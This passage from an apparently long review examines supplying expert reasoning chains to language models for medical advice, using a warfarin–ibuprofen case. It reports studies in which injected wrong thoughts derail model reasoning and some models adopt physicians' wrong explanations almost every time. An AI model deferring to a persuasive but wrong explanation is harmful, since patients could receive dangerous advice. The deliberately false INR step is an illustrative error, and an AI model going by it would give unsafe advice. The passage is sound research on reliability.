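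If GPT-4 was no more accurate with a medical template, the template might still make mistakes easier to spot. Two doctors read 100 of GPT-4's differential diagnoses without seeing the questions or the correct answers. They found false logic or inaccuracies in 65% of the explanations behind wrong answers and 18% of those behind right ones. If GPT-4 is wrong on 22% of questions, as it was with this prompt, a reader who finds a flaw should raise the chance that the answer is wrong to about 50%:

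$$\frac{0.22 \times 0.65}{0.22 \times 0.65 + 0.78 \times 0.18} \approx 0.50$$

If the reader finds no flaw, the chance of an error drops to about 11%. Looking for flaws helps to decide which answers need a second look, but the error rate is still far too high to accept the rest unchecked.

### A template combined with a search

*MedCoT-RAG* (Wang, Khatibi and Rahmani, 2025) combines a template with retrieval-augmented generation. The template has four steps: identify the clinical features, explain what is causing them, weigh the alternative diagnoses, and combine the evidence into a decision. The search scores each document on how closely it matches the question, then favours those that explain causes by adding a bonus for phrases such as "leads to" and for descriptions of how a disease or treatment works. The five highest-scoring documents go into the prompt.

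The researchers used a small open model, Llama 3 8B. On MedQA it scored as follows:

| What the model had | MedQA score |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 53.3% |
| An ordinary medical search | 54.6% |
| A general request for step-by-step reasoning | 57.8% |
| The ordinary search and the general request | 60.6% |
| The causal search and the four-step template | 70.1% |

The gain of almost 17 points from top to bottom is large, and the full system also did best on two other tests. On one of those, though, it beat an existing search-based system by only 0.1 points (74.4% against 74.3%).

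We can't tell from these figures how much the template contributed. The last row differs from the one above it in both the search and the template, so the 9.5-point difference reflects their combined effect. Separating the two effects would take at least one more test, either of the four-step template with the ordinary search or of the causal search with the general request. Wang and colleagues write that removing either part lowers accuracy noticeably, but none of their comparisons removes just one.

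The template also suits some questions better than others. It fits a patient with unexplained symptoms, but the patient with the sore knee doesn't need a diagnosis, so listing the possible causes of knee pain wouldn't help. The pharmacist's four-step template fits her question but would be useless for a rash.

### A template for deciding whether to see a doctor

Some templates imitate how people decide quickly with incomplete information. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) tested two of these on ten ChatGPT models. In each of 45 cases, the models read a real person's description of symptoms and recommended emergency care, a visit to a doctor or self-care. Two physicians had agreed on the right answer for each case.

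One template draws on research into how experienced people make decisions. It prompts the model to consider whether the situation matches a typical case, what people usually do then, and whether that would work here. If it wouldn't, the model is to change the plan and test it again. The other template prompts the model to form an interpretation, look for details that don't fit, and revise the interpretation if necessary. A third prompt, used for comparison, requested only the recommendation.

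Every model answered every case ten times under each prompt, for a total of 13,500 answers. Overall accuracy was 63.3% with the plain prompt, 67.6% with the typical-case template and 66.7% with the other template. The improvement came mainly from the 13 self-care cases. With the plain prompt, the models correctly recommended self-care in these cases 13.4% of the time and otherwise mostly sent people to a doctor unnecessarily. The typical-case template raised this to 29.8%. GPT-4.1 went from never recommending self-care in these cases to doing so 43.8% of the time.

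GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, hardly changed. On self-care cases, it went from 0% to 3.1% without extended thinking and from 0.8% to 0% with it. Kopka and Feufel suspect that OpenAI had shifted the model towards recommending professional care in a way that prompts do not undo. A template that works on one model may therefore stop working on its successor, and a hospital would have to repeat its tests after every update.

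Models that do not think before answering may have improved mainly because both templates asked for an analysis before the recommendation, while the plain prompt asked only for the recommendation. The study did not test whether a general request for reasoning would have helped as much. Most of the models that already think at length also improved, which suggests that the particular steps helped too.

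The larger gap is safety, because a template that makes a model more likely to recommend self-care could also make it miss emergencies, and only two of the 45 cases were emergencies. The models recognised both every time with the plain prompt, but with the second template GPT-4.1 recommended an ordinary appointment in 4 of 20 answers on those cases. Kopka and Feufel stress that two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and a clinic would want many more before using such a prompt with patients.

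### From related terms to a case-specific chain

In-Context Padding gives the model something about the question at hand without asking an expert to write it. Wu, Wu and Yang (2024), in *Guiding Clinical Reasoning with Large Language Models via Knowledge Seeds*, designed it for questions from China's medical licensing exams. It has four steps:

1. A small language model picks out the medical terms in the question and its answer options, such as diseases, symptoms and drugs.
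2. A program looks these terms up in a knowledge graph, a network of linked medical terms, and finds about ten others that are likely to matter. Wu and colleagues call these "knowledge seeds".
3. The program adds the seeds to the prompt, after the question and the options.
4. The main model analyses the question step by step with the seeds in view, and answers.

The expertise enters through the graph. Wu and colleagues built it from thousands of old exam questions with written explanations. If a question mentions warfarin and its explanation mentions platelets, the link from "warfarin" to "platelets" gets one count. The program then adjusts the counts so that words found in almost every explanation don't crowd out the informative ones:

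$$v_{ij} = \frac{\hat{v}_{ij}}{\sum_{k} \hat{v}_{ik}} \times \lg\frac{m}{1 + c_j}$$

Here $\hat{v}_{ij}$ is the count for the link from term *i* to term *j*, the sum covers all links from term *i*, *m* is the number of terms in the graph, and $c_j$ is the number of explanations that contain term *j*.

In an invented graph of 10,000 terms, the links from "warfarin" have 600 counts in total. "Platelets" has 30 of them and appears in 99 explanations altogether, so its weight is 30/600 × lg 100, or 0.10. "Treatment" has 60 counts but appears in 4,999 explanations, so its weight is 60/600 × lg 2, or about 0.03. "Platelets" therefore ranks higher despite having half as many counts. The program ranks the candidates this way for every term in the question, adds up the ranks and keeps the ten best.

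The seeds helped GPT-3.5 on both exam sets, but more on clinical medicine. With worked examples in the prompt as well, its score on the clinical medicine questions rose from 54.83% to 58.83%, or 24 more correct answers out of 600. On a broader set that also covered dentistry, pharmacy and traditional Chinese medicine, its score rose from 50.00% to 51.33%, or eight more correct answers. The researchers tried GPT-4 on only 50 of the broader questions, and it got one more right with the seeds.

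The exam's own explanation contained only 31% of the seeds when the model went on to answer correctly and 28% when it did not. The worked examples were meant partly to teach the model which seeds to use and which to ignore.

A list of terms lacks the reasoning that connects them. For the patient with the sore knee, the seeds might include "platelets", "INR" and "stomach bleeding". These would point the model to the right topics, but the graph records only that terms occur together. "The INR responds to platelets" and "the INR does not respond to platelets" would add the same count. The exam explanations contained the reasoning that the pharmacist's second step is meant to supply, but counting terms discarded it.

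A full case-specific chain, such as the pharmacist's five steps, keeps that part. Outside medicine, Cheng and colleagues found that models given a complete chain from a stronger model came close to matching the stronger model. But somebody has to write the chain. Liu and colleagues call it prohibitively expensive for clinicians to write thousands by hand, so they studied reasoning drafted by a model.

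Their method suggests a way to produce a case-specific chain with less expert effort. A doctor makes the decision, a model drafts the reasons, and the doctor corrects the draft before a second model uses it to answer the patient. The doctor could not skip the correction, since even the best prompt in the fertility study averaged 4.18 out of 5 for clinical accuracy. A model asked to justify a decision may also produce a persuasive justification for a bad one, and Liu and colleagues did not test how DeepSeek-R1 would respond to a wrong plan.

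### Who reasons, what it costs and what an expert can check

| What the expert supplies | Who reasons about this patient | Expert time | What the expert can check in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | The model, by imitation | Hours, once | The examples, but not how the model applies them |
| A template | The model, in a set order | An hour or so, once | The order of the steps, but not what the model writes under them |
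| A case-specific chain | The expert | Minutes for every question | The whole argument, but not the final wording |

The times in the table are rough guesses, but they show how the pharmacist's workload grows. Suppose a pharmacist needs an hour to write a detailed worked example and five minutes to write a chain for one patient. Six examples take six hours, enough time to write 72 chains. A service that answers 1,000 questions a month would need about 83 hours of chain-writing every month, whereas the examples are written only once. At 400 words each, the six examples add about 3,000 tokens to every prompt, which makes each answer slower and more expensive but takes no more of the pharmacist's time.

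The comparison changes if a pharmacist has to read every reply before it goes out. A reply that follows a case-specific chain should be quick to check, because the pharmacist already knows the argument and only has to see whether the reply keeps to it. With examples or a template, the pharmacist has to judge new reasoning each time. If that takes five minutes, it cancels out the time saved by not writing a chain for each case.

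Without such a reader, researchers have to rely on testing instead of checking. They can try a set of worked examples on 200 past cases and have doctors rate the results, as Liu and colleagues did, to estimate how often the reasoning will be sound. But they can't know in advance whether it will be sound for the next patient, as they could with a case-specific chain, provided the model follows it.

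The pharmacist could also write one chain for each common situation instead of one for each patient. Most of the warfarin chain applies to anyone on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen, and software could fill in the age, the INR and the other medicines. A few hundred chains might cover a large share of a pharmacy's questions, and an expert could check all of them beforehand. The system would then have to match each patient to the right chain, as PrecAIse had to match each request to the right statistical tool. If it made mistakes as often as PrecAIse's small model did, about one patient in 20 would get an answer based on a chain written for a different situation.

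## What supplied reasoning does to hallucination

If software matches a patient to the wrong chain of expert reasoning, the model can follow its prompt perfectly and still give her false advice. Some researchers would call that a hallucination because the reply contradicts the medical facts of her case, while others would not because it agrees with the prompt. Their hallucination figures are hard to interpret until they separate this failure from cases where the model departs from its prompt.

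### Four ways to get the ibuprofen answer wrong

The reply to the patient with the sore knee could still fail her in several ways, even with her INR of 2.4 and the pharmacist's five steps in the prompt.

| Failure | Example | Why it is a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting the prompt | "Your INR was too high last week." | The prompt gives an INR of 2.4, which is in range |
| Contradicting medical fact | "Ibuprofen gel never enters the bloodstream." | The skin absorbs a little of it, though the prompt doesn't mention gel |
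| Adding an unsupported detail | "Your knee pain comes from arthritis." | It may be true, but neither the prompt nor medical knowledge supports it |
| Omission | The reply never mentions signs of bleeding | She may not know when to get urgent help |

The first three are kinds of hallucination. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) applies a similar division to each claim in a model's reasoning. One test checks whether the patient's record contradicts the claim. Another compares the claim with a medical reference and, if the reference doesn't settle it, with passages from a collection of 346,691. The claim counts as a factual contradiction if either source refutes it, and as a fabrication if neither settles it. A true claim missing from both sources would therefore count as a fabrication.

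*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) combines the three kinds of hallucination into one category. A response passes only if every relevant claim is present in the input and medically sound. Under that rule, a chatbot hallucinates if it correctly tells a patient that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys when her prompt doesn't mention kidneys.

Thought injection makes the chain part of the input. If the pharmacist added a line about kidneys to the chain, the same sentence in the same reply would no longer count as a hallucination. The measured rate could therefore fall without any change in what patients read. A fair comparison has to check replies written with and without the chain against the same facts and medical evidence.

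### A chain is not evidence for its own steps

Supplied reasoning should work best against the first failure. Step 2 of the pharmacist's chain repeats the INR of 2.4 and explains what it means, so a reply that reports a high INR would have to contradict the prompt twice.

The chain does not prevent the second failure in the same way, because its author may be wrong. Suppose the pharmacist had written that an INR of 2.4 shows the patient's platelets are working. The model would probably repeat this, and a haematologist would immediately spot a hallucination that someone comparing the reply with the prompt would miss. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI agents, argues that a coherent but factually unsound chain is especially dangerous because its fluency suppresses suspicion. A patient told only that "ibuprofen is fine" might ask why, but may not if the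 reply includes a tidy explanation about platelets.

Grounding an answer in evidence means tying it to something a reader can check independently of the author. For step 2, the pharmacist could add the warfarin label's warning about a normal INR and cite the label. The survey recommends this kind of traceability as a more useful goal than eliminating hallucination.

Checking answers against evidence can produce false alarms. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that splits each answer into claims, checks them against passages from European heart guidelines and corrects those that fail. An audit found 284 true hallucinations in the first drafts. After correction, 32 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error. However, only 44.7% to 50.6% of the claims that the checking model rejected were actually hallucinations.

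The checker had to decide from five short passages whether a guideline contradicted a sentence, and whether the passages concerned the same kind of patient. In the warfarin question, for example, a checker that had only the US label, which tells doctors to monitor patients on both drugs, might reject the pharmacist's fourth step, although the step is compatible with the label.

### What a tight chain leaves out

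The safest way to avoid false statements is to say less. A reply that only told the patient to ask her pharmacist would contain no hallucinations, but it would tell her nothing new about ibuprofen.

The pharmacist's instruction forbids the model to add medicines, doses or reassurance, but lets it add a warning. A stricter instruction to add nothing at all should prevent more invented details. But if the pharmacist had forgotten step 5, it would also discourage the model from mentioning blood in the stools, which it might otherwise have done. A chain that forbids all additions therefore passes its author's omissions on to the patient. This is a prediction from how prompts work, not an experimental result, but studies without supplied chains show how much rates of hallucination and omission can differ.

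In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, reviewers judged five AI systems on 50 cancer scenarios without knowing which system had written each response. OpenAI's o1-preview had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%, but the reviewers rated only 8.0% of its responses completely comprehensive and 36.0% at least mostly comprehensive.

Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, studied questions about mental health, many of them from people in distress. GPT-4o wrote 2,075 questions by combining a person's background, topic, circumstances and tone, and the open model Llama 3.3 answered them. Three annotators marked each answer for hallucination, meaning incorrect or fabricated clinical content, and for omission, which included leaving out essential safety guidance that the person had not asked for.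 Senior experts settled disagreements.

Hallucinations appeared in 6.5% of the answers and omissions in 13.2%. The gap was widest for crisis and suicidality, where 4.3% of answers contained a hallucination and 36.2% an omission. Judged by hallucinations alone, the model would have seemed safer than average on these questions, even though it left out vital information most often there. Ni and colleagues call omission a "silent" failure because an answer can be warm and coherent but leave out the number of a crisis line.

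They also paired answers that had omissions with answers that had none, matching the questions on background, topic and tone. The questions that led to omissions described the person's circumstances at greater length (21.6 words versus 12.9) and in more complex language. Tests that use short, simple questions may therefore underestimate how often omissions occur.

In this study, the model received no supplied reasoning and was tested with only one prompt, so the result is a baseline rate and can't show the effect of supplying reasoning. The study does suggest where supplied reasoning could help. Ni and colleagues recommend a structured step that adds safety information whenever a message shows signs of crisis, though they did not test whether such a step reduces omissions. The pharmacist's fifth step serves the same purpose for bleeding.

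### How researchers count hallucinations

The usual standard is to have clinicians read the replies, although they often disagree. In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) asked three medical students to judge 100 answers about patients' hospital records. The students' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.287, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One student, who had not yet started clinical training, applied a stricter standard than the other two. In *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), two evaluators with medical backgrounds agreed much more closely, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.92, but the questions concerned medical images and did not require reading long hospital notes.

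A clinician can also miss a false detail that looks plausible. Someone who read the reply to the patient without seeing her record could not tell that "your INR was 3.4" was wrong. Omissions are even harder to notice, because the reader has to think of what is missing.

Paying clinicians to read thousands of replies is expensive, so many researchers use another language model as the judge. The judge's findings depend heavily on its instructions. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) compared judges on clinical notes that a model had written from 100 consultations. A judge that applied a strictly literal standard reported a hallucination rate of 35.2%, against 10.4% from human annotators. When the instructions allowed reasonable clinical inferences, the judge's rate for the same notes fell to 9.1%. For example, a literal judge might mark "is at increased risk of bleeding" as a hallucination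 if the patient with the sore knee had said only that she took warfarin.

A judge can match the human average and still flag different sentences than humans do. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, six models judged summaries for radiologists. Their scores for consistency with the experts on hallucination ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and explaining the rating scale in detail helped only some models. The judges missed real hallucinations and reported ones that did not exist.

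A factuality score tries to avoid open-ended judgement by comparing each reply with a prepared list. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Outputs Enable General-Purpose LLMs to be Medical Experts*, used questions that came with statements a good answer must include and others that would be nice to include. A small language model decides which statements the reply supports or contradicts. The score is then:

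$$F = \frac{C - H + 100}{2}$$

*C* is the percentage of must-have statements that the reply includes, and *H* is the percentage of all listed statements that it contradicts.

For the patient with the sore knee, the must-have statements might be that she should avoid ibuprofen, that her INR does not make it safe and that paracetamol is the usual alternative. A reply that included all three and contradicted none of them would score 100. It would still score 100 if it also told her to take vitamin K tablets to protect her stomach. That advice is false and could counteract her warfarin, but a false claim lowers the score only if it contradicts a listed statement, and none mentions vitamin K. A blank reply would score 50 because it includes none of the statements but contradicts none either.

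The paper contains an example of this weakness. A patient who takes the allergy drug Zyrtec asks whether she can also take hydroxyzine. The reply scores 100 despite two errors. It calls Zyrtec a popular "anticholinergic" drug, although it is an antihistamine, and then discusses hydrocortisone and hydrocodone, which she didn't ask about.

Special test sets each measure one type of failure. Some contain nonsensical questions or suggest a wrong answer, and others plant a false detail in a patient's case. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests how models respond when asked about things that don't exist. Such tests are good for comparing models because the researchers know in advance what the model should reject. But a model's failure rate on these tests may not match how often it misleads patients, who mostly ask about real drugs.

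### When the model writes the reasoning

The most favourable results for written reasoning come from a comparison of 11 models on seven kinds of medical hallucination task. Chain-of-thought prompting significantly reduced hallucination in 86.4% of the tests against a plain prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* cites the comparison for a different finding, that general-purpose models hallucinated less than medically specialised ones. The median share of responses without hallucinations was 76.6% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for specialised ones.

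Adding internet search had less consistent effects in an earlier round with older models. Gemini 2.0 Thinking did best with it, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini gained less. Retrieved text can also fail to help a model that cannot reconcile it with what it learned in training.

The models wrote all of this reasoning themselves, so the comparison does not test thought injection. Doctors who audited the remaining errors attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing, and the rest to other problems such as gaps in knowledge. The pharmacist's chain supplies causal reasoning, so it might prevent some errors that a model makes even when it thinks step by step.

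Results for models trained to reason at length are less encouraging. *PhantomBench* found that reasoning models hallucinated more than others. They were more likely to hold back when asked directly whether something existed, but did worse on the other types of question. Longer thinking was not clearly the cause, since GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but says researchers still debate whether this holds for models that have completed a full course of training.

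### When researchers supply the steps but not the content

Guo and colleagues' method, Med-SoCoT, uses a reasoning template in which the model has to understand the question, recall medical knowledge, analyse it, assess risks, add useful information, suggest what to do next and refer to reliable sources. The prompt also contains a worked example about a genetic disorder. The model therefore supplied nearly everything it said about each new question, following the order of reasoning that the researchers set.

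| Model | Plain question | General request for reasoning | Seven-step template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 45.5 | 56.7 | 85.8 |
| Llama 3.1 3B | 78.6 | 80.2 | 84.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 77.7 | 83.5 |

These are average factuality scores across five sets of patients' questions. Gemma's score with the plain question is below the 50 that a blank reply would get, so part of its large gain may reflect its low starting score.

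The main results also combine completeness and contradiction in one score, so they cannot show how much each contributed or whether hallucination fell at all. Gemma gained 29.1 points over the general request for reasoning, but that gain could come entirely from including 58.2 percentage points more of the must-have statements, with no change in contradictions. The template includes instructions to write 400 to 500 words and cover causes, symptoms, treatment and prevention, which should make the answer more complete.

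Guo and colleagues also removed one step at a time from the template. Gemma's score fell by 6.6 points without the analysis step and by 1.2 without the knowledge step. But the full template scored 71.6 in this experiment and 85.8 in the main results for what appears to be the same model and benchmark, so the experiment is weak evidence about which steps matter. For the pharmacist, the study supports using a template to get fuller answers from small, older models, but it provides little evidence about whether the template stops them from inventing things.

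### When the prompt shows the model past mistakes

An expert could instead show the model where others went wrong. Liao and colleagues collected such mistakes by asking BioMistral, a small medical model, 962 questions about hospital discharge notes, of which it got 348 wrong. In an invented example of one type of error, the model lists only two of a patient's four discharge medicines, leaving out warfarin. A chatbot that relied on that list might not warn her about ibuprofen.

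Liao and colleagues treat every wrong answer as a hallucination, including omissions. GPT-4o, which also judged the answers, labelled 98.0% of the wrong ones as having factual errors, 82.2% as having incomplete reasoning and 5.2% as having fabricated sources, and an answer could have more than one label. Their results therefore measure accuracy, and a method could improve them by making answers more complete without reducing false statements.

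They then tested several prompts on five models. Some prompts included a correct answer about a patient with similar notes, or a similar mistake with its correction. Others asked for reasoning. In the self-critique method, the model answers and then looks for the most serious error in its answer. If it finds one, it tries again using its diagnosis of the error and an example from a similar patient, then decides whether the new answer is better. *Towards Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Self Reflection* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had already reported that having a model generate and check its own medical knowledge made answers more factual.

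| Model | No help | Similar correct answer | Similar mistake, corrected | Evidence first, then answer | Self-critique with an example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 53.8% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 52.9% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 76.9% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.1% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 86.5% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.7% | 88.6% | 86.9% | 87.7% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.4% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 93.7% | 93.4% |

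Similar examples alone had almost no effect on hallucination. Patients with similar notes may have different questions, and a correct answer about one patient's medicines doesn't help a model find the date of another's operation. The examples also gave answers and corrections without the expert reasoning that connected them to the notes, which thought injection is supposed to add.

Self-critique helped four of the five models, though Qwen3 did slightly better, at 94.3%, when it gave its conclusion first and then explained it. BioMistral, which got worse with self-critique, could take in only about 4,000 tokens, which long hospital notes nearly filled, and it often failed to follow the instruction to criticise itself.

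The sizes of the gains are uncertain. GPT-4o agreed with the students' majority verdict on 94 of 100 answers, but accepted 2 of the 13 that the students had marked wrong. Liao and colleagues corrected for these errors with a standard formula:

$$p = \frac{\hat{p} - f}{t - f}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the accuracy GPT-4o reported, *t* is the share of right answers it accepted (0.954), and *f* is the share of wrong answers it accepted (0.154). For example, the formula raises Qwen3's accuracy from 92.4% to 96.3%. The estimate of *f* is based on only 13 wrong answers, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 42%.

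The corrected results are also inconsistent with the uncorrected ones. With self-critique, BioMistral's corrected accuracy rose from 48.1% to 50.4%, but its uncorrected accuracy fell. The formula can't turn a fall into a rise, so the two sets of results must come from different runs or different versions of the method. DeepSeek improved most in both, by 5.0 points before correction and 9.0 after. The other models' corrected gains were between 1.2 and 2.3 points, and those for BioMistral and Qwen3 were not statistically significant.

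The study is only partly relevant to thought injection. The correct answers in the examples came from outside the model and were verified by clinicians, but the model itself diagnosed each error. Liao and colleagues report no results for self-critique without an example, so the example's contribution is unknown. The method also took roughly three times as long as a direct answer, a delay that a patient waiting for a reply would notice.

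### When the reasoning comes from outside

Yang, Yuan and colleagues came closer to testing a supplied chain. They took 7,031 questions about medical images and had a strong model, Qwen3.5-Plus, write a reference chain for each. Each chain had three parts: what the image shows, the medical knowledge needed and the reasoning that combines them. Another model kept only chains that supported the right answer. The researchers then replaced parts of a weaker or different model's chain with the reference version and let that model continue from there.

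The table shows how many percentage points this added to accuracy, averaged over 11 models, on the four sets of questions.

| Question set | Medical knowledge replaced | Image description replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA | 33.4 | 13.8 | 43.4 |
| MedFrameQA | 15.7 | 13.2 | 24.7 |
| PathVQA | 12.3 | 12.7 | 22.1 |
| VQA-RAD | 4.6 | 15.5 | 20.0 |

Supplied text helped most where the models' own version was poor. On MedXpertQA, 43.1% of the models' knowledge passages contained hallucinations, compared with 13.7% on VQA-RAD, where supplying the knowledge added little. Similarly, a pharmacist's explanation of the INR should help a model that misunderstands it but have little effect on one that already understands it.

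Correct text sometimes caused errors too. On MedXpertQA, supplying the knowledge fixed 64% of the wrong answers but made 10% of the right ones wrong. Some of those reversals may be due to chance, since the models' settings allowed their reasoning to vary between runs.

Models still hallucinated in the final reasoning step when given a correct image description and correct knowledge. The average rate was 2.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, 18.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 30.5% for MedGemma-4B. MedGemma's rate was high partly because it often failed to finish its chain of reasoning. The researchers measured hallucination in this step only after replacing the first two, so there is no rate without the supplied text to compare against. Their before-and-after comparison covers only accuracy. The supplied text also came from a model, not a clinician, and some of it may have made the right answer obvious.

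*Med-StepBench* (2026), which did use clinicians' reasoning, asked models to judge whether statements about a medical image were consistent with the image. When the prompt included a clinician's rationale, all five models caught fewer of the false statements. The share caught fell from 88% to 70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 96% to 74% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even without the rationale, neither of these two was a good detector, since about half of the statements they flagged as false were correct.

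That experiment measured how well models detect false statements, not how often they write them, so it doesn't show that a pharmacist's chain of reasoning would make a chatbot hallucinate more. But it suggests a risk for hospitals that use a second model to check replies. If that model sees the pharmacist's chain, it may accept a false statement because the explanation sounds convincing. Its check would be more independent if it were given the patient's record and the drug label instead.

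None of these studies isolates how a clinician's chain of reasoning affects hallucinations in a model's replies. A study could do this by having the same model answer similar patient questions with and without the chain. Clinicians would then check all the replies against the same evidence and count each kind of failure. A third group of replies, written with only the clinician's conclusion, would show whether the reasons have any effect beyond that of the conclusion.

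Such a trial would take a lot of work. If hallucinations appeared in 6.5% of ordinary replies, as in the mental-health study, researchers would need about 680 replies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall by half. At five minutes per reasoning chain, a pharmacist would spend about 57 hours writing the reasoning, and reading the replies would take additional time.

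## What happens when the supplied reasoning is wrong

A pharmacist who writes hundreds of reasoning chains will sometimes get a step wrong. The harm to the patient depends largely on whether the mistake affects the chain's conclusion and whether the model follows the mistake.

### One false step in the warfarin chain

Step 2 of the pharmacist's chain warns that the patient's INR of 2.4 does not make ibuprofen safe. Suppose the pharmacist had written this instead:

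> 2. The INR measures her overall risk of bleeding, so her INR of 2.4 makes a few days of ibuprofen safe.

If the other steps stay the same, the chain contradicts itself, because step 4 is still to avoid ibuprofen unless her doctor agrees. A model that follows step 2 will tell her she can take it, while one that follows step 4 will give the right advice but may repeat the false explanation. She could then rely on that explanation to take ibuprofen the next time her knee hurts and her INR is in range.

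*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) suggests that a model would usually follow the stated conclusion. It tested fairly small open models on reasoning chains that ended with a line such as "The answer is X". When the steps supported a different answer from that line, the models tended to give the line's answer. The pharmacist's recommendation comes in step four of five rather than on a closing line, so the finding may not fully apply.

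A real mistake would probably affect other steps too. A pharmacist who thought that the INR covered every bleeding risk would also write a different step 4, perhaps allowing ibuprofen for five days while the INR stays in range. Only step 1 would then count against the conclusion, and the model would need its own medical knowledge to see that the conclusion was wrong. Experiments that alter one step and leave the conclusion unchanged therefore give the model an easier problem than a mistaken expert would.

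*VeriDx* (2026) shows how much later reasoning depends on the early steps. Models had to diagnose patients in stages, listing possible diagnoses, choosing examinations and revising both as results came in. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.38 and 0.54 when it did all of this itself, between 0.44 and 0.62 when specialists supplied the first list and examination plan, and between 0.84 and 0.86 when they supplied the second list and plan too. The last increase may be partly because the specialists had left the model little to work out.

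### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

*Can LLMs Correct Physicians, Yet?* (Sayin, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) was an early medical test of wrong explanations. It tested three small open models, now long out of date, on 445 yes-or-no questions from PubMedQA, each with the research abstract needed to answer it. The study added a simulated physician's answer to the prompt, either alone or with an explanation. GPT-4 wrote both the correct and the incorrect explanations.

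Each prompt also included sample conversations in which the model agreed or disagreed with a physician. The researchers tried four arrangements of these samples, and the table gives each model's lowest and highest accuracy across the four.

| Model | No physician | Right answer, explained | Wrong answer, explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 79–81% | 97–99% | 0–5% |
| Mistral 7B | 84% | 87–96% | 50–60% |
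| Meditron 7B | 81–85% | 2–100% | 4–99% |

Llama 2 accepted nearly every explanation it was given. The scores of Meditron, a model trained on medical text, depended almost entirely on the sample conversations in the prompt. With one arrangement of these, it scored 100% after correct explanations and 4% after incorrect ones. With another, it scored 2% and 93%, because it had learned to contradict the physician. A hospital that tested only incorrect explanations would have chosen the second prompt and wrongly concluded that the model was excellent at catching errors.

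The rationale makes a pharmacist's chain useful, but explanations also made Mistral much more likely to adopt a physician's mistake. When the physician gave a wrong answer without an explanation, Mistral still answered 85% to 95% of the questions correctly, but a wrong explanation cut this to between 50% and 60%. Correct answers needed explanations too, since Mistral scored only 43% to 70% without them, well below its score with no physician input.

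### Wrong thoughts in the thinking passage

Yang and colleagues inserted four kinds of unhelpful thought into the models' own reasoning. They tested open reasoning models from 2025 on mathematics, science and coding, but not on medical questions. The warfarin examples below are invented.

| Kind of thought | What it contains | A warfarin version |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Filler with no content | "Let me break this down step by step" |
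| Irrelevant | A solution to an unrelated question | An explanation of photosynthesis |
| Misdirecting | A solution to a slightly different question | Whether someone who does not take warfarin can take ibuprofen |
| Incorrect | A faulty solution to the right question | A normal INR makes ibuprofen safe |

When the researchers asked the models to classify these thoughts, most models recognised the first three kinds, and the largest were almost perfect on irrelevant ones. The models were poor at recognising incorrect thoughts, even though they could often solve the same questions from scratch. A pharmacist's faulty reasoning would fall into the incorrect category, since it would deal with the right patient and drugs.

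The models were worse at recovering from faulty thoughts than at recognising them. They scored above 70% without inserted thoughts, but every kind of inserted thought lowered their accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of the original score. Larger models did not reliably recover better. When given the opening tenth of an irrelevant thought, the smallest of the five main models, with 7 billion parameters, scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, with 70 billion. Two other families of models showed a similar pattern.

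Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures after these short irrelevant openings. In 28 of them, the model continued in the style of the inserted text. It reconsidered at least once in 29 of the 30, but only to check details within the wrong line of reasoning. A medical chatbot might similarly check that 2.4 lies between 2.0 and 3.0, then approve the ibuprofen.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, got much more reassuring results. They took correct chains that nine open models had written for problems in mathematics, science and logic, cut each chain off at one of five points, and tampered with it there. They might add a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued from its own damaged chain eight times. In most conditions, nearly all problems still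 had a correct majority among the eight answers. Larger models generally recovered better, and early damage did more harm than late damage. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise reports that reasoning models often reach a correct answer after an injected error has corrupted their chain.

The two sets of results differ mainly because of the context in which the mistake appeared. In the tests by von Recum and colleagues, the model had usually written some sound reasoning before the mistake, and every model had already solved the problems. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the model had no earlier reasoning of its own to return to. Von Recum and colleagues consider this setup less realistic and closer to an attack on the model, which is fair if the aim is to study how models handle their own mistakes. But prefilling a pharmacist's reasoning also starts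 the thinking passage with someone else's reasoning, so Yang and colleagues' harsher test is more relevant to thought injection.

The style of the chain may also matter. When von Recum and colleagues had another model reword a chain without changing its meaning, expressions of doubt such as "wait" became rarer and accuracy fell. Models that recovered from damage often did so after expressing doubt. Pharmacists write confidently, and a model that continues in that style might be less likely to stop and check, though the experiment did not include chains written by experts. Recovery also takes time. Misleading or irrelevant insertions sometimes more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

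### Newer models and a mistaken clinician

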